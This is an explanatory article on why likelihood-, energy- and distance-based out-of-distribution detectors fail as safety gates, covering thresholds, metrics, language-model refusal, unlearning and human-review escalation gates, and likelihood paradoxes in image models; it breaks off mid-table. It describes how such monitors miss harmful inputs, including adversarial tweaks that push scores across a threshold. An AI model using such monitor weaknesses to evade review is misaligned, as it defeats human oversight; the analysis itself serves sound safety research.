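# How energy and likelihood based out-of-distribution detectors fail as safety gates

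## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how its score becomes a safety gate

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a new input differs from a chosen body of data. Machine-learning models tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data and can fail on other inputs, often with high confidence. A detector is meant to catch those other inputs before anyone acts on the model's output. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion but is given a picture in a clinic of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion at all. The model will still output one of the lesion types it was trained to recognise.

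Much of the research on detectors comes from computer vision. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, where the detector's output can determine whether the model refuses a request, treats a subject as one it has unlearned, or sends a conversation to a human reviewer.

Any such detector needs a reference distribution, a score and a threshold. The reference distribution is the source of ordinary inputs, such as photographs of animals or harmless requests to a chatbot. Nobody can write that distribution down, so developers work from a sample of it, called the reference data. An input from the reference distribution is in-distribution, and an input from a different one is out-of-distribution, or OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in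 a region where the reference distribution has almost none. By that definition, photographs of cars are OOD for a collection of labelled animal photographs.

The OOD score S(x) is a number that rises as an input x looks more unusual, and the threshold λ is the cut-off:

x is flagged as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and accepted if S(x) < λ.

This comparison becomes a gate once an action depends on it. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) mention two such actions, calling in a human or falling back on a more conservative policy.

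### Four kinds of score

A generative model learns to produce data like its training data. Likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to an input. A familiar input should have a high likelihood, so detectors use the negative log-likelihood as the OOD score.

For text, the likelihood-based score is perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average negative log-likelihood per token. A token is a word or a piece of one. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if there were 20 equally likely options.

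The energy score does without a generative model. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it from an ordinary classifier's logits, the raw numbers the classifier outputs before it turns them into probabilities. Large logits give low energy, so high energy counts as unusual. (Liu and colleagues threshold the negative of the energy, which runs the other way.)

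Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a set of reference points, scaled by their spread in each direction. A gap of a given size therefore counts for more in directions where the reference points vary less. The points are usually a network's internal activations, not the raw pixels or words.

### Setting the threshold from acceptable data

A developer can set the threshold λ without any examples of what the gate is supposed to catch. The developer scores a held-out sample of acceptable inputs and sets λ so that a small, chosen share of the scores lies above it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) choose 1%. Their held-out set contains 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 score above λ.

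An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is attractive as a safety gate when the dangerous inputs are ones nobody has thought of yet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call the threshold on the detector's score a safety-critical design choice. They object to the common practice of adjusting it to each OOD test set, because a deployed system has one threshold and its operators cannot know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. They would tune it on in-distribution data, or on a separate OOD set not used in the final test.

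Setting the threshold on acceptable data fixes how often the detector flags acceptable inputs, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show this with ODIN, an out-of-distribution detector for images, and a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. At that threshold, it missed 4.3% of pictures from Tiny ImageNet (varied objects), 11.4% from LSUN (scenes), and 50.9% from SVHN (house numbers).

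### Recall, false alarm rate and AUROC

Suppose a gate scores ten prompts. The five acceptable ones score 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9; the five harmful ones score 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10. With the threshold at 7, the gate flags the prompts that score 7, 8, 9 and 10.

Recall is the share of unacceptable inputs that the gate flags, here three of five, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would raise recall to 100%, but the gate would then flag three of the five acceptable inputs.

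AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random input that should be flagged scores higher than a random acceptable one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The example has 25 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

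Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't require them to choose a threshold, but a gate needs one. One of the detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated has an AUROC above 0.95, yet its scores for ordinary and OOD inputs lie very close together. If its threshold is set slightly too low, the detector flags many ordinary inputs, and if it is set slightly higher, a large portion of the OOD inputs get through.

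### "FPR at 95% TPR" has two meanings

Many papers also report the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, called FPR95 or FPR at 95% TPR. Authors differ on which group of inputs they call positive, so FPR95 measures different things in different papers.

In many image papers, in-distribution inputs are the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector *accepts* when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, defines it this way. Liu and colleagues use the same definition, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it.

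Other authors treat the inputs they want to catch as the positives. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language-model safety, uses FPR95 for the share of safe prompts that its detector *flags* when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Image papers also differ on this, since Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive too.

The ten prompts show the difference, using 80% instead of 95% because the sample is so small. A threshold that accepts 80% of the acceptable prompts lets through 40% of the harmful ones, while a threshold that catches 80% of the harmful prompts flags 60% of the acceptable ones. Both results are "FPR at 80% TPR" for the same scores, but the first is a miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate and the second is a false alarm rate at a fixed recall.

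Papers use the name FPR95 for two different error rates, which makes results easy to misread. For CIFAR-10 classifiers that use the highest class probability as a confidence score, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.9%, and Liu and colleagues report 51.0%. These figures can't be compared directly, because they measure opposite errors and the OOD test sets differ. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that papers which cite one another switch between the two versions "without explicit clarification", and proposed separate names. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the positive class and the direction of the score are both reversed.

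The thresholds also differ in the data needed to set them. Finding the one that accepts 95% of acceptable data takes only enough acceptable data, while finding the one that catches 95% of harmful prompts takes a sample of harmful prompts. Ganguly and colleagues choose the second threshold using each test set. Their detector learns from safe text alone, but their FPR95 is measured at a threshold that could not be found from safe text alone.

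### Three gates on language models

*Trust The Typical* describes a gate for refusing potentially harmful prompts. Its score measures how far a prompt lies from a collection of safe prompts in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings sit close together. A high score marks the prompt as a potential threat, which the system can then refuse. The same check can stop an answer midway through generation. If the gate misses a harmful request, the request reaches the model and whatever other safeguards it has. A false alarm turns away someone with a legitimate request. Because the score measures unfamiliarity, false alarms will tend to affect people whose requests look least like the prompts in the collection.

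*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The training raises the model's energy on material it should forget and keeps it low on material it should retain. At run time, the system computes the energy at each token of the model's response and averages the highest few values. If the average exceeds the threshold, the system replaces the response with a refusal. The threshold is the midpoint between the average target energy levels for the forgotten and retained data, so this gate does rely on examples of what it should catch.

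A false alarm here withholds knowledge the model was meant to keep. A miss is worse, because the user receives the original response. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer available. If they are right, then among the subjects the model was meant to forget, the gate is most likely to miss those whose deletion failed and which the model can still leak information about.

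Feng and colleagues study escalation. They score whole conversations, including the model's responses, and combine the OOD score with that of a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect unsafe conversations. A high combined score can block the response or send the conversation to the developer for review. If the gate misses misbehaviour, nobody examines it. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and there can be many. For example, if 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a gate with 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would send reviewers about 10,000 harmless conversations and 60 harmful ones. Recall, the false alarm rate and AUROC don't reflect how rare harmful conversations are.

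### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In all three gates, the score does not measure the property that the gate is meant to act on. An unusual input may be harmless, the model may be unsure of an answer that is unrelated to a forgotten subject, and a strange conversation may not require any action from a reviewer.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that OOD detection for image classifiers is a stand-in for the real aim, which is to reject the model's mistakes. It rejects unusual inputs that the model handles correctly and accepts familiar-looking ones that the model gets wrong. In one example, brightening CIFAR-10 pictures lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*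 (2024) accordingly defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is out of distribution.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, find that the scores don't directly measure whether an input is out of distribution. Distances between a classifier's internal features show whether those features are atypical, and scores based on logits show whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign. Neither establishes that the input came from outside the training distribution. For example, a classifier that knows only cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

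Definitions used for language models can blur the distinction between out-of-distribution and harmful inputs. Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out-of-distribution, because they must deviate from natural language. That is plausible for a jailbreak full of odd formatting, but much less so for a dangerous question in plain English. Their formal set-up also counts off-topic queries as part of the harmful distribution, although these can be harmless.

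Feng and colleagues distinguish between a guard model, which assesses whether a conversation is safe, and an OOD detector, which assesses whether it resembles anything seen before. They measured what happens when the two assessments differ by translating harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the detector's reference data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but combined with a Mahalanobis detector, it flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, the figure fell to 7.6%. Whether a conversation counts as unusual depends on which data the developers happened to collect, but that data has no bearing on whether the conversation is harmful.

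Even where unusual and harmful do coincide, the score or the threshold can fail. Researchers have documented five such failures, mostly in image models, and it is a separate question whether each recurs in the language-model gates:

- Overconfident likelihoods: a generative model rates unfamiliar inputs as more probable than its own training data.
- Unanchored energy scores: ordinary classifier training leaves the overall level of the energy undetermined.
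- Adversarially shifted scores: someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input that carry its score across the threshold.
- Near-distribution failures: an input resembles the reference data in most respects, differs in the one that matters, and scores as ordinary.
- Calibration drift: the inputs or the model change after the developer has set the threshold, and the gate's real error rates change with them.

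## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than their training data

Generative models give every picture a likelihood, and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that these models often give unfamiliar pictures higher likelihoods than their training data. This is a problem for gates that reject pictures whose likelihood is too low. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of check for neural networks in 1994. By 2018, generative models could produce good pictures, and many researchers had expected their likelihoods to reveal unfamiliar inputs.

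### House numbers score as more likely than animals and vehicles

Three kinds of image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers, than to their own training pictures. The first, Glow, is a normalizing flow, which converts a picture through reversible steps into a list of numbers that should look like random draws from a bell curve. Its likelihood is exact. The second, PixelCNN, is an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The third, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses a picture into a code and reconstructs the picture from that code. Its likelihood is only approximate.

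Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. The table gives the averages for Glow, including those for a second pair of datasets, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Glow trained on | Its training pictures | Test pictures from the same collection | Unfamiliar pictures |
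|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN's pictures of house numbers an average log-likelihood about 1.1 bits per dimension higher than it gives CIFAR-10 test pictures. Each picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. A gate that flags low likelihoods would therefore accept house numbers more readily than CIFAR-10 pictures. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for this pair, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

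Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihoods than ImageNet's to SVHN and, by a smaller margin, to CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100. The reversal occurred in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST, as out-of-distribution detection requires.

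Blank pictures were the most likely. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey picture took 0.589 bits per dimension and random noise took 15.773. A likelihood gate would therefore easily catch noise but let a blank picture through.

The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd pictures did not cause these averages. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

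### Mean, variance and curvature

To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two parts:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here f is the flow's transformation. The first term is the log-density of the transformed picture under the bell curve, and the second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around the picture. The first term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. This suggested that the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihood, so the researchers built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every picture, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

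They then approximated the gap mathematically. Let p* be the training distribution and q the unfamiliar one, and suppose that both have the same average picture. Expanding the log-likelihood around that average gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariances of the two distributions and H is the curvature of the model's log-density at the average picture. If the density peaks there, the log-density curves downwards and H is negative. A collection that varies less than the training data then has a higher expected likelihood.

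SVHN fits this description. Its average picture is close to CIFAR-10's, but its pixels vary less. Summed within each colour channel, its pixel variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the constant-volume Glow, the learned weights only multiply these differences by squared numbers, so no setting of the weights can reverse the sign. That would explain why an ensemble didn't help. The analysis also predicts that fading pictures towards grey, which shrinks their variance, raises their likelihood, and this happened with both datasets.

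Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. It is accurate only near the average picture, and the result about signs covers only the constant-volume model. It also does not explain why a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though the model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than the pictures it does generate.

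### The most likely point in 3,072 dimensions

An ordinary bell curve behaves in the same way once it has enough dimensions. Take a list of d = 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If r is the distance of the list from the centre, where every number is 0, its log-density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − r²/2

which is highest at the centre. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers that average 1 each, so for a random sample it is close to 3,072, and r is close to √3,072 ≈ 55. Samples therefore lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre, and nearly all of them lie between 53 and 58. The log-density at the centre exceeds theirs by r²/2, or about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the centre is denser by a factor of about e^1,536.

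Samples almost never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, and the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r^3,071. A shell at half the samples' distance from the centre is denser than the shell where they lie by a factor of about e^1,152, but its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^3,071, or about e^2,129. Its total probability is therefore smaller by a factor of about e^977.

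The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Formally, it contains the points whose negative log-density is within some margin ε of its average, which is the entropy H of the distribution:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the bell curve, the typical set is the thin shell around r = 55. With ε set to 120 nats, this shell contains more than 99% of samples but excludes the centre, where the density is highest.

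### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

If unfamiliar pictures can have unusually high likelihoods, a detector should flag pictures whose likelihoods are too high as well as those whose likelihoods are too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test based on this idea. The test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of pictures and flags the batch if the result is too far from the training average in either direction. It sets the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out ordinary pictures.

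With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two pictures and all batches of ten. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged only 20% of CIFAR-10 batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25.

Testing inputs in batches is a problem for a gate, which usually has to decide about one input at a time. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that in most applications inputs don't arrive in groups that are all ordinary or all unfamiliar.

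The test also fails when two datasets have similar likelihoods. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures per batch. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, the CIFAR pictures had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new CelebA faces did, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR pictures and accept the faces.

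The house numbers in SVHN probably don't sit near the centre of Glow's bell curve either. In the standard Glow, their bell-curve term was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, which puts them slightly further from the centre. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested distance from the shell in Glow's transformed space, they caught only 35% of SVHN batches of 25, against 100% for the test on the full likelihood. The Gaussian example shows how a point can be both very likely and almost never sampled, but it doesn't show where the house numbers lie.

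*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the densest region. Its test uses a transformation that turns training pictures into white noise, and flags any input that the same transformation does not turn into white noise.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the reasoning behind such tests. Their example amounts to tossing a coin many times when it lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable series is all heads, but it is outside the typical set, whose members have about 75% heads. Replacing one of those members with the all-heads series produces a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and almost total share of the probability therefore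 can't justify treating it as the boundary of the familiar.

### Simple pictures, and ratios that correct for them

Blank pictures have the highest likelihoods and noise has the lowest, which suggests that likelihood depends on how simple a picture is. Serrà and colleagues tested this by scoring 12 image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Three grey-scale collections with large black backgrounds ranked next after the single-colour pictures. The researchers also averaged pictures of random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily as the pictures became simpler.

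They measured complexity by compressing each picture with a lossless format such as PNG and counting the bits per dimension, L(x). For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. File size alone would have been about as good, or as bad, an OOD score as the likelihood. Their repair subtracts one from the other, with both in bits per dimension:

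S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

On this score, a picture is unusual if the model needs many bits to encode it compared with a general-purpose compressor. For SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and to 0.929 with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN.

The correction did little to help detect unfamiliar pictures that were about as complex as the training data. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.535 for CIFAR-100, and for Tiny ImageNet it fell from 0.642 to 0.589. Glow did better on CIFAR-100, at 0.736, but part of that score may not come from unfamiliar content, because CIFAR-10's own test pictures scored 0.618 against its training pictures, when the ideal is 0.5.

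A compressor can be treated as a very general probability model, so this score is a likelihood ratio. Ren and colleagues proposed a different ratio in 2019, blaming the reversal on backgrounds, such as the black pixels around an MNIST digit, which can dominate the likelihood. Their method trains a second model on randomly altered versions of the training data and compares the two likelihoods. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. Serrà and colleagues point out that relying on this condition is a weakness, and that the second model also has two settings to tune.

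Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a general reason why ratios help. For pictures from any distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P_θ breaks into two parts:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

The divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) measures how badly the model P_θ fits Q, the distribution of unfamiliar pictures, and is the quantity a detector needs. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied those pictures are, regardless of the model. If Q has low enough entropy, its average log-likelihood can exceed that of the training data even though the model fits Q worse.

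As a rough check, the 2018 figures put SVHN test pictures at 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10. The pictures' entropy is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.332, or about 1,000 bits per picture, comes from the CIFAR-10 model's worse fit to SVHN. Comparing the likelihoods of SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model hides this misfit, because CIFAR-10 pictures take even more bits, 3.464 per dimension.

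In a ratio between P_θ and a reference model R, the two H(Q) terms cancel on average over a collection of pictures, though not for every picture, and only the difference between the divergences remains. To work as a detector, the ratio also needs a reference that fits the unfamiliar pictures at least about as well as the familiar ones. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar pictures the model will receive can't guarantee that. Zhang and colleagues make the same point from statistical theory, where a likelihood ratio is the best possible test if its second model correctly describes the unfamiliar inputs, but has less power to detect others. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite work that found these ratios do poorly with VAEs.

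### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A value of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a value of 0.3 has density 0.6, so 0.3 looks more unusual. If the same measurement is recorded as y = x⁴, the density of y is 1/(2x²), which is about 0.6 at x = 0.9 and 5.6 at x = 0.3. The ranking reverses, although the data are the same and both densities are exactly right.

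One possible fix is to choose a representation in which low density matches what people mean by unfamiliar, but that requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates can't raise a density of zero. If CIFAR-10's true distribution gives house numbers no density, a perfect model would give them the lowest density in every representation. This reply doesn't apply to real flows, which give some density to every picture. But coordinates can't fully explain the reversal, because the PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments showed it too. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to a fixed list of pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change their probabilities.

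### What flows learn about pictures

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers that make up flows such as Glow and RealNVP. Each layer divides its input into two parts, leaves the first unchanged, and uses it to shift and rescale the second. Larger scaling factors raise the volume term, but they also push the result away from the centre of the bell curve unless the shift has first cancelled most of that second part. In effect, a picture has a high likelihood if the layers can predict one part of it from the other.

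With the usual checkerboard division, visible pixels surround the hidden ones. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow that has learned this from pictures of clothing can apply it to digits. Large patches of one colour are especially easy to predict, which would explain why simpler pictures get higher likelihoods.

The researchers then divided pictures into top and bottom halves, so that the flow mostly couldn't use neighbouring pixels to predict each other. Instead, one layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. This worked for digits even though the flow had been trained only on pictures of clothing.

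The training objective does not prevent a model from rating unfamiliar pictures as more likely than its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that any bounded density can be changed to give any finite set of other pictures an arbitrarily high density while every training picture keeps its own, so the training likelihood stays the same. Which of these densities a normalizing flow learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

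"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" describes two changes meant to steer flows away from local prediction. One divides the image so that information must pass through more layers, and the other puts a narrow bottleneck in the networks that compute the shift and scale. With either change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave FashionMNIST images higher likelihoods than MNIST images. However, a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN images slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

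Training the flow on embeddings, the internal features that an image classifier computes from a picture, was more effective. The classifier had been trained on ImageNet, so its features reflected the objects shown. Flows trained on the embeddings of SVHN or CelebA had AUROCs close to 100% against the other collections, but the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the original problem case, was only 73%. This approach also depends on the classifier having learned features that separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

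Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute part of the problem to the bell curve itself, called the prior. If the training data form separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes, a model has to stretch a single bell curve to cover them, which leaves high density in the gaps. They replaced the prior with a mixture of well-separated curves, one for each cluster. Models trained on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers then gave MNIST images a much lower likelihood.

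Models with a single bell curve still gave MNIST comparatively high likelihoods when trained only on trousers or only on sneakers, so covering gaps was not the only problem. The repair also didn't extend well to more varied data. The researchers used only small subsets of each collection because the full collections would have needed many clusters. Even the pictures under one CIFAR-10 label were so diverse that the researchers had to divide them further, and the effect on Glow was still limited.

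### Small errors in a good model

Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the model estimates the density poorly. They think it is reasonable to assume that samples from the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never include a house number. If so, a correct model would give house numbers zero density, and a plain likelihood test would work.

A small error can make an image model rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible familiar pictures, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. A model that moves slightly more than 1% of the total probability onto the unfamiliar pictures makes each of them more probable than any familiar one. It still generates familiar pictures almost 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them falls by about 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar pictures,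 moving about 0.01% is enough. Such an error will barely change measures of how well the model generates pictures or predicts new ones from the same collection.

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) had made a similar case with a simpler example. A bell curve fitted to data with separate peaks spreads out to cover them all, so its highest point can fall where there is almost no data. Their fix uses batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using averages over many inputs. Taking those averages from the incoming batch lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar batches, but like the typicality test, it needs a batch of inputs from the same source.

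If the model is at fault, the direct fix is to train it differently. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN when trained on both to raise the likelihood of the first and lower that of the second. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, and likelihoods for the familiar pictures remained high. The models can therefore separate the collections, but this training requires examples of the pictures to be rejected, which a gate for unforeseen inputs doesn't have.

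Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector using a single score per input can beat guessing against every possible unfamiliar distribution, even if it knows the true density of the familiar one. For example, moving each point from a two-dimensional bell curve onto a diagonal line, without changing its distance from the centre, produces an obviously different pattern. But the points' densities under the original curve have the same distribution as before, so neither a likelihood test nor a typicality test can tell the two patterns apart. Every repair therefore depends on an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter.

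### Diffusion models and local dimension

The reversal also occurs in newer models than those of 2018. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports it in diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. One trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST pictures than to FashionMNIST pictures. The paper also reports that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to its own generated pictures than to unfamiliar ones.

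One explanation involves local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a picture can change and still resemble the data around it. Simple pictures have fewer such directions, so a model can concentrate density sharply around them while giving the region almost no total probability.

A mixture of two bell curves in three dimensions illustrates how unfamiliar data can have a higher probability density than familiar data. The familiar curve is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and very thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The unfamiliar curve is wide in only one direction and has a tiny share δ of the total probability. Its peak is denser than the familiar curve's whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in a billion, the unfamiliar peak is about 1,000 times denser, even though only one sample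 in a million comes from that curve.

This explains the asymmetry between collections. Unfamiliar pictures with more dimensions than the training data would occupy more volume. A high density there would therefore give them a high total probability, and the model would generate such pictures.

The corresponding repair accepts a picture only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high enough. One way to estimate the dimension with a diffusion model is to add a little noise to the picture many times and record the direction in which the model would push each noisy copy back. These directions are roughly perpendicular to the surface on which similar pictures lie, so subtracting the number of independent directions from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface. Kamkari and colleagues report that this rule matches or beats other methods using the same models.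 It still cannot detect an unfamiliar picture whose likelihood and local dimension are as high as those of familiar pictures.

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues described the paradox as not yet conclusively explained, though several of the explanations are compatible. They show how a region can have high density and almost no probability, and they credit the work on flows with explaining why house numbers end up in such a region. Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would still rate house numbers highly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that it could, if the two distributions overlap. If the distributions don't overlap, the formula they use gives house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, and they accept that the finite values seen in practice suggest the models' fit is part of the problem. Nobody has the true distribution to check against, and Zhang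 and colleagues concede that their assumption of no overlap is untestable.

On either view, better picture generation won't necessarily make likelihoods safer to use in a gate, because a model can generate good pictures while its likelihoods are badly wrong in regions it almost never samples.

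## The energy score and what it leaves undetermined

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score to avoid the failures of generative models, and argued that it still tracks how probable an input is. The score detects many unfamiliar images better than the classifier's confidence does. But training a classifier does not determine its overall energy level, so the argument about probability does not hold in general.

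### From logits to energy

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The energy comes from a formula in physics, where a state's probability is proportional to exp(−energy/T) and T is the temperature. Liu and colleagues treat each pairing of an input x with a label y as a state with energy −f_y(x). Summing over the labels gives the free energy of the input alone:

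E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

At T = 1, the sum is the denominator of the softmax, which the classifier computes anyway. For the logits (5, 1, 0), the sum is 148.4 + 2.7 + 1 = 152.1, so the energy is −5.02 and the top probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976. The energy is always close to minus the largest logit, and with ten classes they differ by at most log 10, or about 2.3.

The older score is the top probability itself, often called softmax confidence. At T = 1, the two scores are related by

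log max_i p_i(x) = E(x) + max_i f_i(x)

In the example, this is −5.02 + 5 = −0.02. Familiar pictures tend to have low energies and high top logits, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph from CIFAR-10 and a house number from SVHN. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave them top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

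### A large gain at one threshold

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, that had been trained on CIFAR-10. They used six collections of unfamiliar pictures. For each score, the table gives the AUROC and the share of these pictures accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Accepted by softmax confidence | Accepted by energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
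|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
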